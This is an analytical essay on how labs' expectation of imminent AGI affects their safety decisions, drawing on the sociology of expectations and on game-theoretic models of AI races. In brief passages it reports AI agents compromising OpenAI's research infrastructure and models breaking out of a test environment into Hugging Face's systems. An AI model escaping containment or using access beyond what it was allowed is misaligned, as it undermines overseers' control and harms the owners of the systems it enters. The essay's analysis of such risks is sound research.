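# How the shared expectation of imminent AGI shapes safety choices inside AI labs

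## What AI labs expect and which safety choices it could affect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. The frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are openly trying to create it. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Their leaders say that AGI is close and that it could be extremely dangerous. Since September 2026, OpenAI's president has said that it may already be here.

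Observers disagree about how the expectation of imminent AGI affects the way labs handle its dangers. Some think it makes labs race, because if AGI is only a few years off, a rival might build it first during any extra month of testing. Others think it makes labs cautious, because hardly anyone prepares for a catastrophe from a machine they don't expect to exist. Sceptics think the talk of imminent AGI mainly brings in money and political authority. Judging between these accounts first requires knowing what the labs expect, when they expect it, and which of their decisions the expectation could change.

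### What the labs mean by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for "Exceptional AGI", a system that performs at the "99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI (Fortune, 2025). The company instead refers to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people.

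These are different targets. Under OpenAI's definition, a system could qualify while the best specialists still beat it, as long as it outperformed people at most paid work. DeepMind requires performance near the top of the skilled population but excludes physical work, so a system could qualify without being able to wire a house. Anthropic's image of a country implies many systems working at once, as well as a high level of ability.

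According to The Decoder, OpenAI and its backer Microsoft once used a fourth definition, which also required AGI to earn early investors around $100 billion. That definition no longer has a role in their contract. When reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in September 2026 whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That may be too harsh, but there is now no agreed test for whether a lab has reached AGI.

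### Recursive self-improvement

Partly for that reason, attention has shifted to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison remarked in *Research acceleration* (Willison, 2026) that RSI seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI". Labs use this term differently too. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses it only for the end point, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says it is not there yet. OpenAI calls that end point "full RSI" and speaks of progress towards it.

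The idea is old. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could go to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Whether it would follow depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Shah and colleagues set this out with a standard growth model. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $I$ the research effort that goes into improving it:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

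Here $\theta$ is a constant, $\beta$ captures how much harder new improvements become as the easy ones go, and $\lambda$ captures how much extra effort helps. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers $c$. Better software then means more effective researchers, so $I = cA$, and

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta + 1}$$

If $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1, each improvement speeds up the next and growth keeps accelerating. If it is less than 1, the growth rate falls over time. The best data come from chess software, where the estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In other fields, such as computer vision, the median estimate is above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the experiments that AI research needs, so it overestimates the speed of progress. Shah and colleagues conclude only that a runaway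 loop is plausible.

If recursive self-improvement (RSI) is merely plausible, that is enough to alter a lab's planning, because progress could speed up so much that developers would have very little time to notice a problem and react. Competition also affects planning. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the company directs its research towards RSI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier.

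The labs can also cite evidence from their own work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Both companies report that people still choose the goals, and at OpenAI a human had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

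Not everyone accepts the extrapolation. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that systems built on language models will never rival human intelligence, according to To Vima. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports wider doubts.

### The dates lab leaders have given

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI gave no date for AGI, writing that the timeline "remains uncertain". It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

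People at the labs later began to give dates. Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, said that AGI might arrive as soon as 2025 or 2026, according to Fortune. In its statement on the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, Anthropic expected its "country of geniuses" "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In April, Shah and colleagues called themselves "highly uncertain" but found it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030. That September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, 2025). In a January 2026 essay, Amodei still expected the "country of geniuses" within a year or two if the exponential trend continued, which he said was "not certain" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

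In September 2026, some industry leaders began to say that AGI had already arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Altman said the same day that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" (The Next Web, *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*). Within the week, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Nvidia sells chips to the labs, so his statement is evidence more of the industry's mood than of what any lab believes. On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated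 "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The labs' timelines were much shorter than those of the wider field, at least at the time of the last large survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The gap of about seventy years is odd, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named a year for a given probability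 put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

So the survey gives only a rough estimate, and "every task" is a harder standard than OpenAI's "most". It is also dated. The 2022 edition had put the same 50% point at 2060, thirteen years later than the 2023 edition did. Respondents in 2023 thought that solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open questions in mathematics, was more than a decade off. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). The survey still shows that in 2023 a researcher who expected AGI within three or four years was well outside the middle of the profession.

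### The decisions at stake

A safety choice is a decision by a lab about testing, safeguards, disclosure, staffing, release or pace that affects the risk from its models. OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 supplies an example of each kind:

- Testing: OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after it judged that the model's hacking skills might reach the most serious level in its safety policy.
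- Safeguards: on July 20, having discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the software service in which its models trained and restored it with much tighter restrictions.
- Disclosure: it published internal figures on how much of its researchers' work agents now do, which no rule obliged it to do.
- Staffing and computing power: it decided not to put extra effort into models for mathematics research because, Pachocki writes, RSI and automated alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) felt more urgent.
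- Release: it kept Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.
- Pace: after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models that it meant to deploy.

A slowdown can be smaller than it looks if computing power shifts to other models. When new security rules took effect for Astra in August, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total barely changed.

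Labs try to settle some of these choices in advance through a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities in a model to the safeguards they require. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and by the Paris summit more than 16 companies had committed to similar policies. The lab names a capability that would make serious harm possible, sets a threshold for it, and tests each new model on tasks that stand in for that capability. If the model crosses the threshold, the lab has to add protections, such as stronger defences against theft of the model, closer monitoring of users, or access for vetted customers only. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Astra was the first model to reach. A model meets this threshold if it can potentially find and exploit unknown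 flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

On paper, then, a test result triggers a safeguard, regardless of when anyone expects AGI. Expectations affect the earlier work of preparing safeguards. Shah and colleagues note that a lab can time this work by forecasting when a model will cross the threshold. A lab that expects this to happen next year has to start preparing now.

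### Thirty years or three

What would a lab do differently if it expected AGI in thirty years instead of three? The comparison is only valid if everything else stays the same, including the lab's current models, income and rivals.

The clearest documented effect of expecting AGI soon is on the choice of safety research. Shah and colleagues distinguish "anytime" safety measures, which a lab can quickly add to the systems it already builds, from foundational work that might take many years but could make AI much safer. Because they consider AGI by 2030 plausible, they concentrate on the quick measures and leave the foundational work out of scope. A lab planning for the 2050s would have good reason to do more foundational work. Timelines also affect OpenAI's Charter promise to assist a rival, which takes effect only when somebody believes that AGI is about two years away.

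Most of OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 are much weaker evidence. OpenAI delayed Astra because of tests on a model that already existed. A company that thought AGI was a lifetime away would have had the same reasons to hold back a program that might break into well-protected computers. The July shutdown was a response to a break-in. Capabilities that OpenAI had already observed can explain both decisions, whatever it believed about AGI.

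Money is the other rival explanation. Curi and colleagues point out that building AI has become enormously lucrative, and a firm with a profitable product wants to ship the next version whatever it expects to happen in the 2030s. Even the decision about mathematics could reflect either motive. Pachocki cites urgency, but he also wants OpenAI to stay at the frontier, as any AI company would.

The three causes reinforce one another. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for urgency on the grounds that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. So observed capability is the main evidence for the expectation of imminent AGI. That expectation helps attract investment, which buys the computing power that produces more capability.

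The most informative decisions are therefore those a lab made before the dangerous capability existed, at a clear cost to its income, or for a stated reason that includes a date. OpenAI's Charter contains a decision made before the capability existed. In 2018 OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it already expected that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It had no chatbot to sell and no model that could break into computer systems.

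## How a technological promise comes to bind the people who make it

When OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it expected to publish less of its research, it was planning around machines that did not yet exist. Companies and governments often plan for new technologies this way, and since the early 1990s a group of sociologists has studied how it happens. Their field, the sociology of expectations, treats a forecast as something that people use. People can use a forecast to win over an investor or settle an argument about what to work on, and making one can commit them to a deadline, long before anyone knows whether it is right.

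Unlike a forecast of rain, a chip company's forecast of its next chip affects the outcome, because the company's engineers read the forecast and work to meet it. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes studying forecasts for such effects as looking "at the future" rather than into it.

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defines technological expectations as present representations of what future technologies will be like and able to do. An expectation becomes collective when people treat it as shared and have to take it into account, whether or not they hold it themselves. A university whose leaders think AGI is a fantasy may still lose its best AI researchers to companies that expect it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies this work to OpenAI and Anthropic and sums up its main idea, that promising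 a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

### From promise to requirement

In *Promising technology*, a doctoral thesis that is one of the field's founding works, Van Lente (1993) argued that people turn promises into requirements, and he traced this in three settings. At the chemical company AKZO, expectations protected a research project and shaped its agenda. A whole community formed around membranes (thin barriers that separate one substance from another) because of a technology that might one day exist. He used the worldwide race to build high-definition television as a case of a broader promise, that of technology in general in Western culture.

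Scholars call the process the promise-requirement cycle. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone claims that a technology will be able to do something valuable.
2. The claim gets onto an agenda. Research managers, funders or ministries start to discuss it. As Joly and Le Renard (2021) note, promises make a new technology look necessary, or at least highly desirable, so anyone who wants to ignore it now has to explain why.
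3. The technology wins a protected space, meaning funding and freedom from the normal tests of success. Nobody expects it to make a profit yet.
4. The promise becomes a set of requirements. Funders ask what will work by when, and engineers write specifications.
5. People whose jobs, companies or reputations depend on the technology defend it. To keep the protected space they make further claims, and the cycle begins again.

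When a promise becomes a requirement, the change is easy to miss because the wording stays the same. A chemist who says a new membrane could halve the cost of purifying water is offering an opinion. Once a company has given her a laboratory because of that claim, halving the cost becomes her target, and cutting it by only a third is a disappointment.

In a 1998 chapter, van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip called the result a "prospective structure". Social structures such as laws or markets usually exist before the people who act within them, but a prospective structure exists at first only in a shared story about the future. The story includes roles for suppliers, customers, rivals and regulators, and as people take up those roles, they build the arrangement it described.

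### How chip firms turned a forecast into a schedule

The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about once a year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years, and the doubling went on for decades.

The techniques of chipmaking cannot by themselves explain why Moore's law held so well, according to a passage in the volume, edited by Disco and van der Meulen, that includes Van Lente and Rip's chapter. Laboratories planned their work around the predicted values and worked harder when they risked falling short. Firms used the law to decide whether to develop products, such as compact disc players, that needed chips nobody could make yet. Governments subsidised companies that might otherwise have missed the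 predicted value.

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains why chipmakers had a practical need for such a target. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, so changing one means changing the machines and materials for the steps before and after it. Companies therefore have to plan each change long before the chip that needs it exists. Meanwhile, the chip firms had cut back their own long-range research and come to rely on equipment makers, universities and government programmes, none of which could see everything the others were doing. With a common target, each of them knew what to aim for.

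In the 1990s the industry wrote the target into roadmaps. The Semiconductor Industry Association published national ones in 1994 and 1997, and an international one followed. According to Mody, the roadmap came to include benchmarks for almost every aspect of manufacturing. Planners worked backwards from the year a chip was due. A machine that could print features of the required size had to be ready before then, and research on its light source had to come earlier still. The international roadmap's tables marked in red the requirements that no known manufacturing method could meet. These requirements still had deadlines, and laboratories set to work on them.

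Van Gerven recounts in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that Moore could not bring himself to use the term "Moore's law" for a long time. He grew more comfortable with it once he saw that the law had gone from describing the industry to almost steering it.

*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore also designed his law partly to sell chips and beat other firms, first at Fairchild and then at Intel, which he co-founded. Intel could keep to the law only if other companies developed the right materials and equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted it throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps. This arrangement helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s, but the chips did get better. A promise can serve its maker's commercial interests and still be kept, so a sceptic needs to do more than show that AI companies profit from talk of AGI.

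It is harder to say how much of the progress the shared expectation caused. The writer Kevin Kelly argues that the pace was inherent in the materials, and that people could have done little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to a law passed by the US Congress, in that the industry's leading institutions agreed to maintain it because it was useful. Mody is closer to Brock, but accepts that materials limit how fast anyone can learn to make smaller chips. He also points out that people have repeatedly reformulated the law to keep it accurate, and Mollick (2006) finds its reputation as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy at odds with its actual performance. The safest reading is that the roadmap coordinated a great deal of work and helped to set its timing, in a field where physics happened to allow steady improvement.

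AGI has no comparable roadmap. Anyone can count transistors, but there is no agreed test for AGI, and no industry body sets dates for it. The closest equivalents are goals that individual companies set for themselves, such as OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That goal already resembles a requirement in one respect, since OpenAI's staff can miss it.

### Why a doubter may still have to act

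Mody says that even the chief executives of chip companies were largely locked into Moore's law "because they believe their collaborators and competitors are locked in", so their own opinion of the law hardly mattered.

Suppose a company that builds chipmaking machines gives the next step on the roadmap only a 30% chance of arriving on time. Getting ready would cost it $20 million. If the step arrives and the company isn't ready, it loses $100 million in orders. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × $100 million, or $30 million, which is more than the cost of getting ready. So it gets ready, even though it thinks the roadmap is probably wrong.

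The 30% in this example is partly a guess about other people. The step will arrive on time only if enough chip designers, chemical suppliers and customers prepare for it, and each of them is making the same calculation. When the machine builder starts hiring, its suppliers take this as a sign that it believes in the roadmap and raise their own estimates, so an industry can keep to a schedule that few of its members would defend in private.

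The chief executive of an AI lab who privately doubts that AGI is near faces similar pressures. Rivals are recruiting the same researchers with the promise of working on it, and investors are comparing the labs' plans. Pachocki has this kind of reason for steering OpenAI towards recursive self-improvement, which is the need to stay at the frontier. A lab's spending is therefore weak evidence of what its leaders believe about AGI, because it may reflect only what they believe about other labs.

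The same dependence on others can also hold people back. In what researchers call a waiting game, everyone accepts a promise but waits for somebody else to act first. Doubters who are going along with the crowd can also stop once they see others stopping, so a visible and believable change of course by one large company could matter more than a change in anyone's private forecast.

### What the expectation could change at a lab

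If the expectation of AGI binds AI labs the way Moore's law bound chip firms, it should affect how they raise money, what they keep secret and what they work on first.

The most familiar effect is on money. Before a technology works, its developers have only the promise to sell. Brown and Michael observe that in biotechnology a promise could raise a company's share value at once, while nothing obliged the entrepreneurs to deliver in the long run. If the technology failed, investors, patients and public bodies usually bore the loss, and the entrepreneurs moved on to the next field. This leaves few checks on exaggeration. AI labs now earn large sums from products that people use, so they depend less on promises than a biotechnology start-up with no treatment to sell. But that income cannot pay for everything they plan to build, and the expectation of AGI gives investors a reason to cover the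 difference.

The more valuable and imminent AGI seems, the more reason labs have to keep their methods secret. In a slow-moving field, a new training method might have made a good conference paper. Publishing it seems more likely to help competitors if AGI is two years away, and dangerous if the resulting system could do great harm. Secrecy also makes the promise of AGI harder to check, because outsiders cannot see the results on which it rests. Brown and Michael raise a related worry about accountability where some people have much better access to knowledge than others. But a lab needs investors and recruits to believe that it is making progress, so one would expect it to advertise what its models can do and say much less about how it built them.

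An expected date also changes which tasks people put first, since work that would be useful only after that date looks pointless. Expectations can also affect people who never made the promise. Brown and Michael interviewed a British regulator who oversaw xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and cells into people. When the regulator's committee was formed, everyone expected whole organs to come first, so it included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons, although animal cells might also have had uses in the brain. The expectation about which technology was coming had determined which experts would judge its risks. Expecting AGI soon has a comparable effect at Google DeepMind, which prefers safety measures that it can add quickly.

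### The certainty trough

When the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, he found that the most certain people were those who were committed to the missiles but did not do the technical work. They saw only the finished accuracy figures. The engineers who built and tested the systems knew how many judgement calls lay behind each figure, and they had doubts. Critics and supporters of rival technologies also had doubts, for reasons of their own. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work, the line starts high, dips in the middle and rises again. MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough.

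Brown and Michael found a similar pattern in xenotransplantation, but they had to amend the model because scientists who were cautious in the laboratory made bold claims when they were seeking investment. They argue that one person can play both roles. A scientist sees the weaknesses of the knowledge she produces as a researcher, but she moves into the trough, where uncertainty is lowest, when she uses that knowledge as an entrepreneur to attract money. She need not feel any contradiction between the two roles.

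Some evidence from AI supports the trough. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK between 2017 and 2019 and found that influential public figures without technical training in AI had driven much of the talk of utopia and doom. The specialists worried that hype would harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funds, much as Brown and Michael would predict. The late dates that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey also fit the trough.

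But not all of these researchers were close to the technology in the sense that matters now, which is having access to the newest systems. Galanos finished the interviews about three years before ChatGPT appeared, and most people who publish on AI have never worked with an unreleased frontier model. Some of the people inside the labs who know the newest systems best are also among the most confident, including OpenAI's chief scientist. Outside researchers' doubts have also held up poorly on at least one point, the Millennium Prize problems.

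So the frontier labs fit MacKenzie's original model poorly. Their researchers may be confident because they have seen more than anyone else, in which case outsiders should give their forecasts extra weight. But they also often own shares in their companies, and people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to join a company trying to build it. The model assumes that people's positions shape their confidence, but researchers at an AI lab may have taken their jobs because they were already confident.

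Brown and Michael's version suggests that a better test would be to compare what the same people say in different roles. The public record allows only a rough comparison. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers were far more hesitant about dates in a technical plan than Anthropic was in its public statement on the Paris summit. Their version predicts this difference in tone, but the two companies may simply have disagreed.

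### Hype and disappointment

Xenotransplantation also shows how a promise fades. In the early 1990s, new genetic methods let researchers mark animal tissue with features of the human immune system. Many in the field thought that once they overcame hyperacute rejection, the body's immediate attack on a foreign organ, the rest would resemble an ordinary transplant between humans. One British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Then researchers found further immune barriers. By the time Brown and Michael did their interviews, respondents considered their earlier hopes rather naive, and kidney patients' groups had stopped campaigning for the technology.

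The respondents disagreed about what to learn from this. Brown and Michael asked whether stem cells, then an exciting new field, would follow the same path. A kidney surgeon thought not, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was "unnatural" and stem cells were not. A biotechnology researcher at the Edinburgh institute known for its cloning work expected stem cells to run into the same obstacles. In general, respondents closest to laboratory work in biotechnology were more likely to expect that a new field would disappoint as the previous one had.

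In 1995, Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, turned the idea of rise and fall into a famous curve, the "hype cycle". A breakthrough leads to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then a "trough of disillusionment", before the technology climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Van Lente, Spitters and Peine point out in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that consultancies offer such models to help clients decide when to invest, whereas academic studies of hype are more concerned with what expectations make people do.

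The hype cycle is a poor description of how technologies develop. In 2024, The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth of them went from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. Many became widely used without going through these stages, and about six in ten of those that fell into despondency never recovered. Michael Mullany, who reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 onwards, found that few technologies followed an identifiable cycle and that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important ones early.

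The reasoning is also circular. Brown and Michael note that people use high expectations as a sign that a technology is young, and then use its youth to explain the high expectations. Placing a technology on the curve therefore does little more than describe its publicity. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) go further, arguing that social dynamics alone can generate the whole curve, including the recovery. If so, returning enthusiasm doesn't show that a technology has matured.

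AI's version of the cycle is the story of two "AI winters", in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, when investors lost faith and funding fell. Galanos objects that AI is a bundle of applications, many of which kept developing through the supposed winters, and that the metaphor wrongly implies that another winter must come. In Galanos's account, hype tends to move from one social group to another, often under a new name, instead of dying away.

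Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks AGI may escape the usual disappointment because it is "deep hype", a promise to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future. Nobody can check such a promise now, so the excitement can last as long as investors stay interested. A vague promise is also easier to repair. A treatment for one disease either works or doesn't, while the makers of a general-purpose technology can rename it or find a different use for it.

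This is a fair description of some claims about AGI, and the drifting definitions of the term support it. It no longer fits others, because the labs have made dated promises about specific abilities, and some of those dates have passed, as with OpenAI's automated research intern. Claims about what AGI will eventually do for civilisation are still hard to check, but expectations about the next two or three years can be tested. Neither the hype cycle nor the history of AI winters is a good reason to predict that those expectations will fail.

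### Whether the promise is true

The main objection to the sociology of expectations is that it usually leaves open whether a promise is true. Brown and Michael say that contributors to an earlier volume in the field made no predictions about the future of the technologies they studied. This restraint is sound because the people making the decisions did not know the outcome either, so the outcome cannot explain what they did.

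The promise-requirement cycle can occur whether or not the forecast behind it is accurate, so finding it at work in an AI lab is no evidence that the lab's expectations are hype. A town that hears a flood is likely within five years might go through every step of the cycle. The council takes up the warning, sets money aside, hires engineers and demands a wall of a certain height by a certain date, and soon the builders have an interest in defending the forecast. The town may be entirely right to do all this. Whether a lab's safety choices are wise depends a great deal on whether AGI really is close, and judging that requires looking at the technology.

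The choice of cases is another weakness. Moore's law became the standard example because it held, and xenotransplantation drew attention because it had disappointed. The Expectations Network, which scholars in the field set up in 2002, says that early hype in areas such as stem cells and nanotechnology often turns out "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". That may well be so, but famous successes and failures cannot show how often promises in general come true. Judgments about whether a promise has failed can also change. Xenotransplantation looked like a broken promise in 2003, but in March 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient.

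Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing their sample in advance. Alkemade and Suurs (2012), in *Patterns of expectations for emerging sustainable technologies*, collected more than 5,000 expectation events from 2000 to 2008 about several alternatives to conventional transport fuel that competed with one another and with fossil fuels. They compared the patterns they observed with the ones theory predicted. Following all the competitors over a set period prevents a researcher from picking only the winner or the most spectacular loser. Nobody has published a comparable dataset for the claims of AI labs.

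Even without one, the approach can establish who made a particular promise and to whom, when it became a requirement, who came to depend on it, and who would bear the consequences if it failed. It also yields testable predictions. If the expectation of AGI governs what labs do, their safety choices should shift when the expected date shifts, even if their models and income have not changed. Targets should stay in place for a while after the people who set them begin to have doubts. And a lab should find it easier to slow down when it can see its rivals doing the same.

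## The case that expecting AGI soon makes labs race

The argument that short timelines make labs race starts from the claim that whoever controls a powerful enough AI system might be able to overpower everyone else, for instance by military force. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which sets out this view in order to reject it, calls this a "decisive strategic advantage". If such an advantage is available, coming second is worth very little.

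For the prize to make labs race, they also have to expect it soon. A lab that expected AGI in thirty years could spend six extra months on testing and have decades to make up the time. For a lab that expects AGI in two years, six months is a quarter of the time left.

A lab also can't count on its rivals to wait. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models why firms fail to stop together.

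Finally, safety work takes time and computing power. Another month of testing delays a release by a month, and chips running safety experiments can't train the next model at the same time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this an "alignment tax". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a model for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

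If all of this is true, each lab will either do less safety work than it would like or build faster than it thinks wise, even if everyone who works there fears the result. From outside, a lab that halves its testing is obviously taking a shortcut. But a lab can also run every test it promised and still race, by buying more chips and starting the next model sooner, which leaves safety researchers less time to catch up.

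### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model that economists are still extending. Several teams compete to build the first AI. The model has five quantities:

- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $c$ is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$.
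- $\mu$ therefore sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.
- $s$ is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- $e$ is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so a less able team can beat a more able one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and $1 - e$ to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

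The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same $s$, and one of them considers cutting its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning goes up by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ to it and losing is worth $s(1 - e)$, so it gains $se$ each time the cut turns a loss into a win. However, it already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

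$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

Every team chooses total safety if $\mu/en$ is 1 or more, where $\mu$ is how much skill matters, $e$ is the enmity between teams, and $n$ is the number of teams. Below 1, adding teams makes each one less careful, because a team that was already unlikely to win has less to lose by winning with a dangerous system. More enmity also makes teams less careful. When skill matters more, teams take more precautions, because skipping them does little to improve their chances of winning.

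Armstrong and his co-authors then let the teams learn more. With $\mu = 1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is low, as in the bottom row, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

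The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real value of $\mu$ or $e$. The bigger limitation here is that the model leaves out time. Teams choose a safety level only once, after the contest has begun. The model can therefore show why competitors take risks, but not what changes when they come to believe AGI is near.

### Why it matters when the contest ends

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory, can help show why timing matters. Two labs each choose whether to be careful or to cut corners. If both are careful, each gets 3 points. If both cut corners, each gets 1. If only one cuts corners, it gets 5 and the careful lab gets 0. When they play only once, each lab does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

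Things change if the labs expect to face the same choice again, say with every new generation of models. Suppose each lab stays careful until the other cuts corners, and after that cuts corners for good. Let $\delta$ be the chance that there will be another round. A lab that stays careful can expect $3/(1-\delta)$ in total. If it cuts corners now, it gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later one. Being careful is at least as good when

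$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

Below 0.5, the future is too short for the threat of retaliation to sustain restraint. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) likewise note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very fast progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play once, which would weaken their reasons to cooperate.

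The expected number of rounds, counting the current one, is $1/(1-\delta)$, so a threshold of 0.5 means two rounds. If each round lasts six months, the labs can hold back as long as they expect the contest to last at least another year. With these payoffs, believing that AGI is three years away would not be enough to make them race.

A bigger prize makes restraint harder. If cutting corners against a careful rival is worth 21 instead of 5, the threshold rises to $(21-3)/(21-1) = 0.9$, or ten rounds (five years). A lab that thinks AGI brings a decisive advantage should therefore abandon restraint much earlier than one that sees it as another profitable product.

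Certainty about when AGI will arrive is even worse. If both labs know which round is the last, neither has a reason to be careful in it, because the other can't retaliate afterward. That removes the reason to be careful in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the present. So it may help somewhat that the labs' forecasts are vague.

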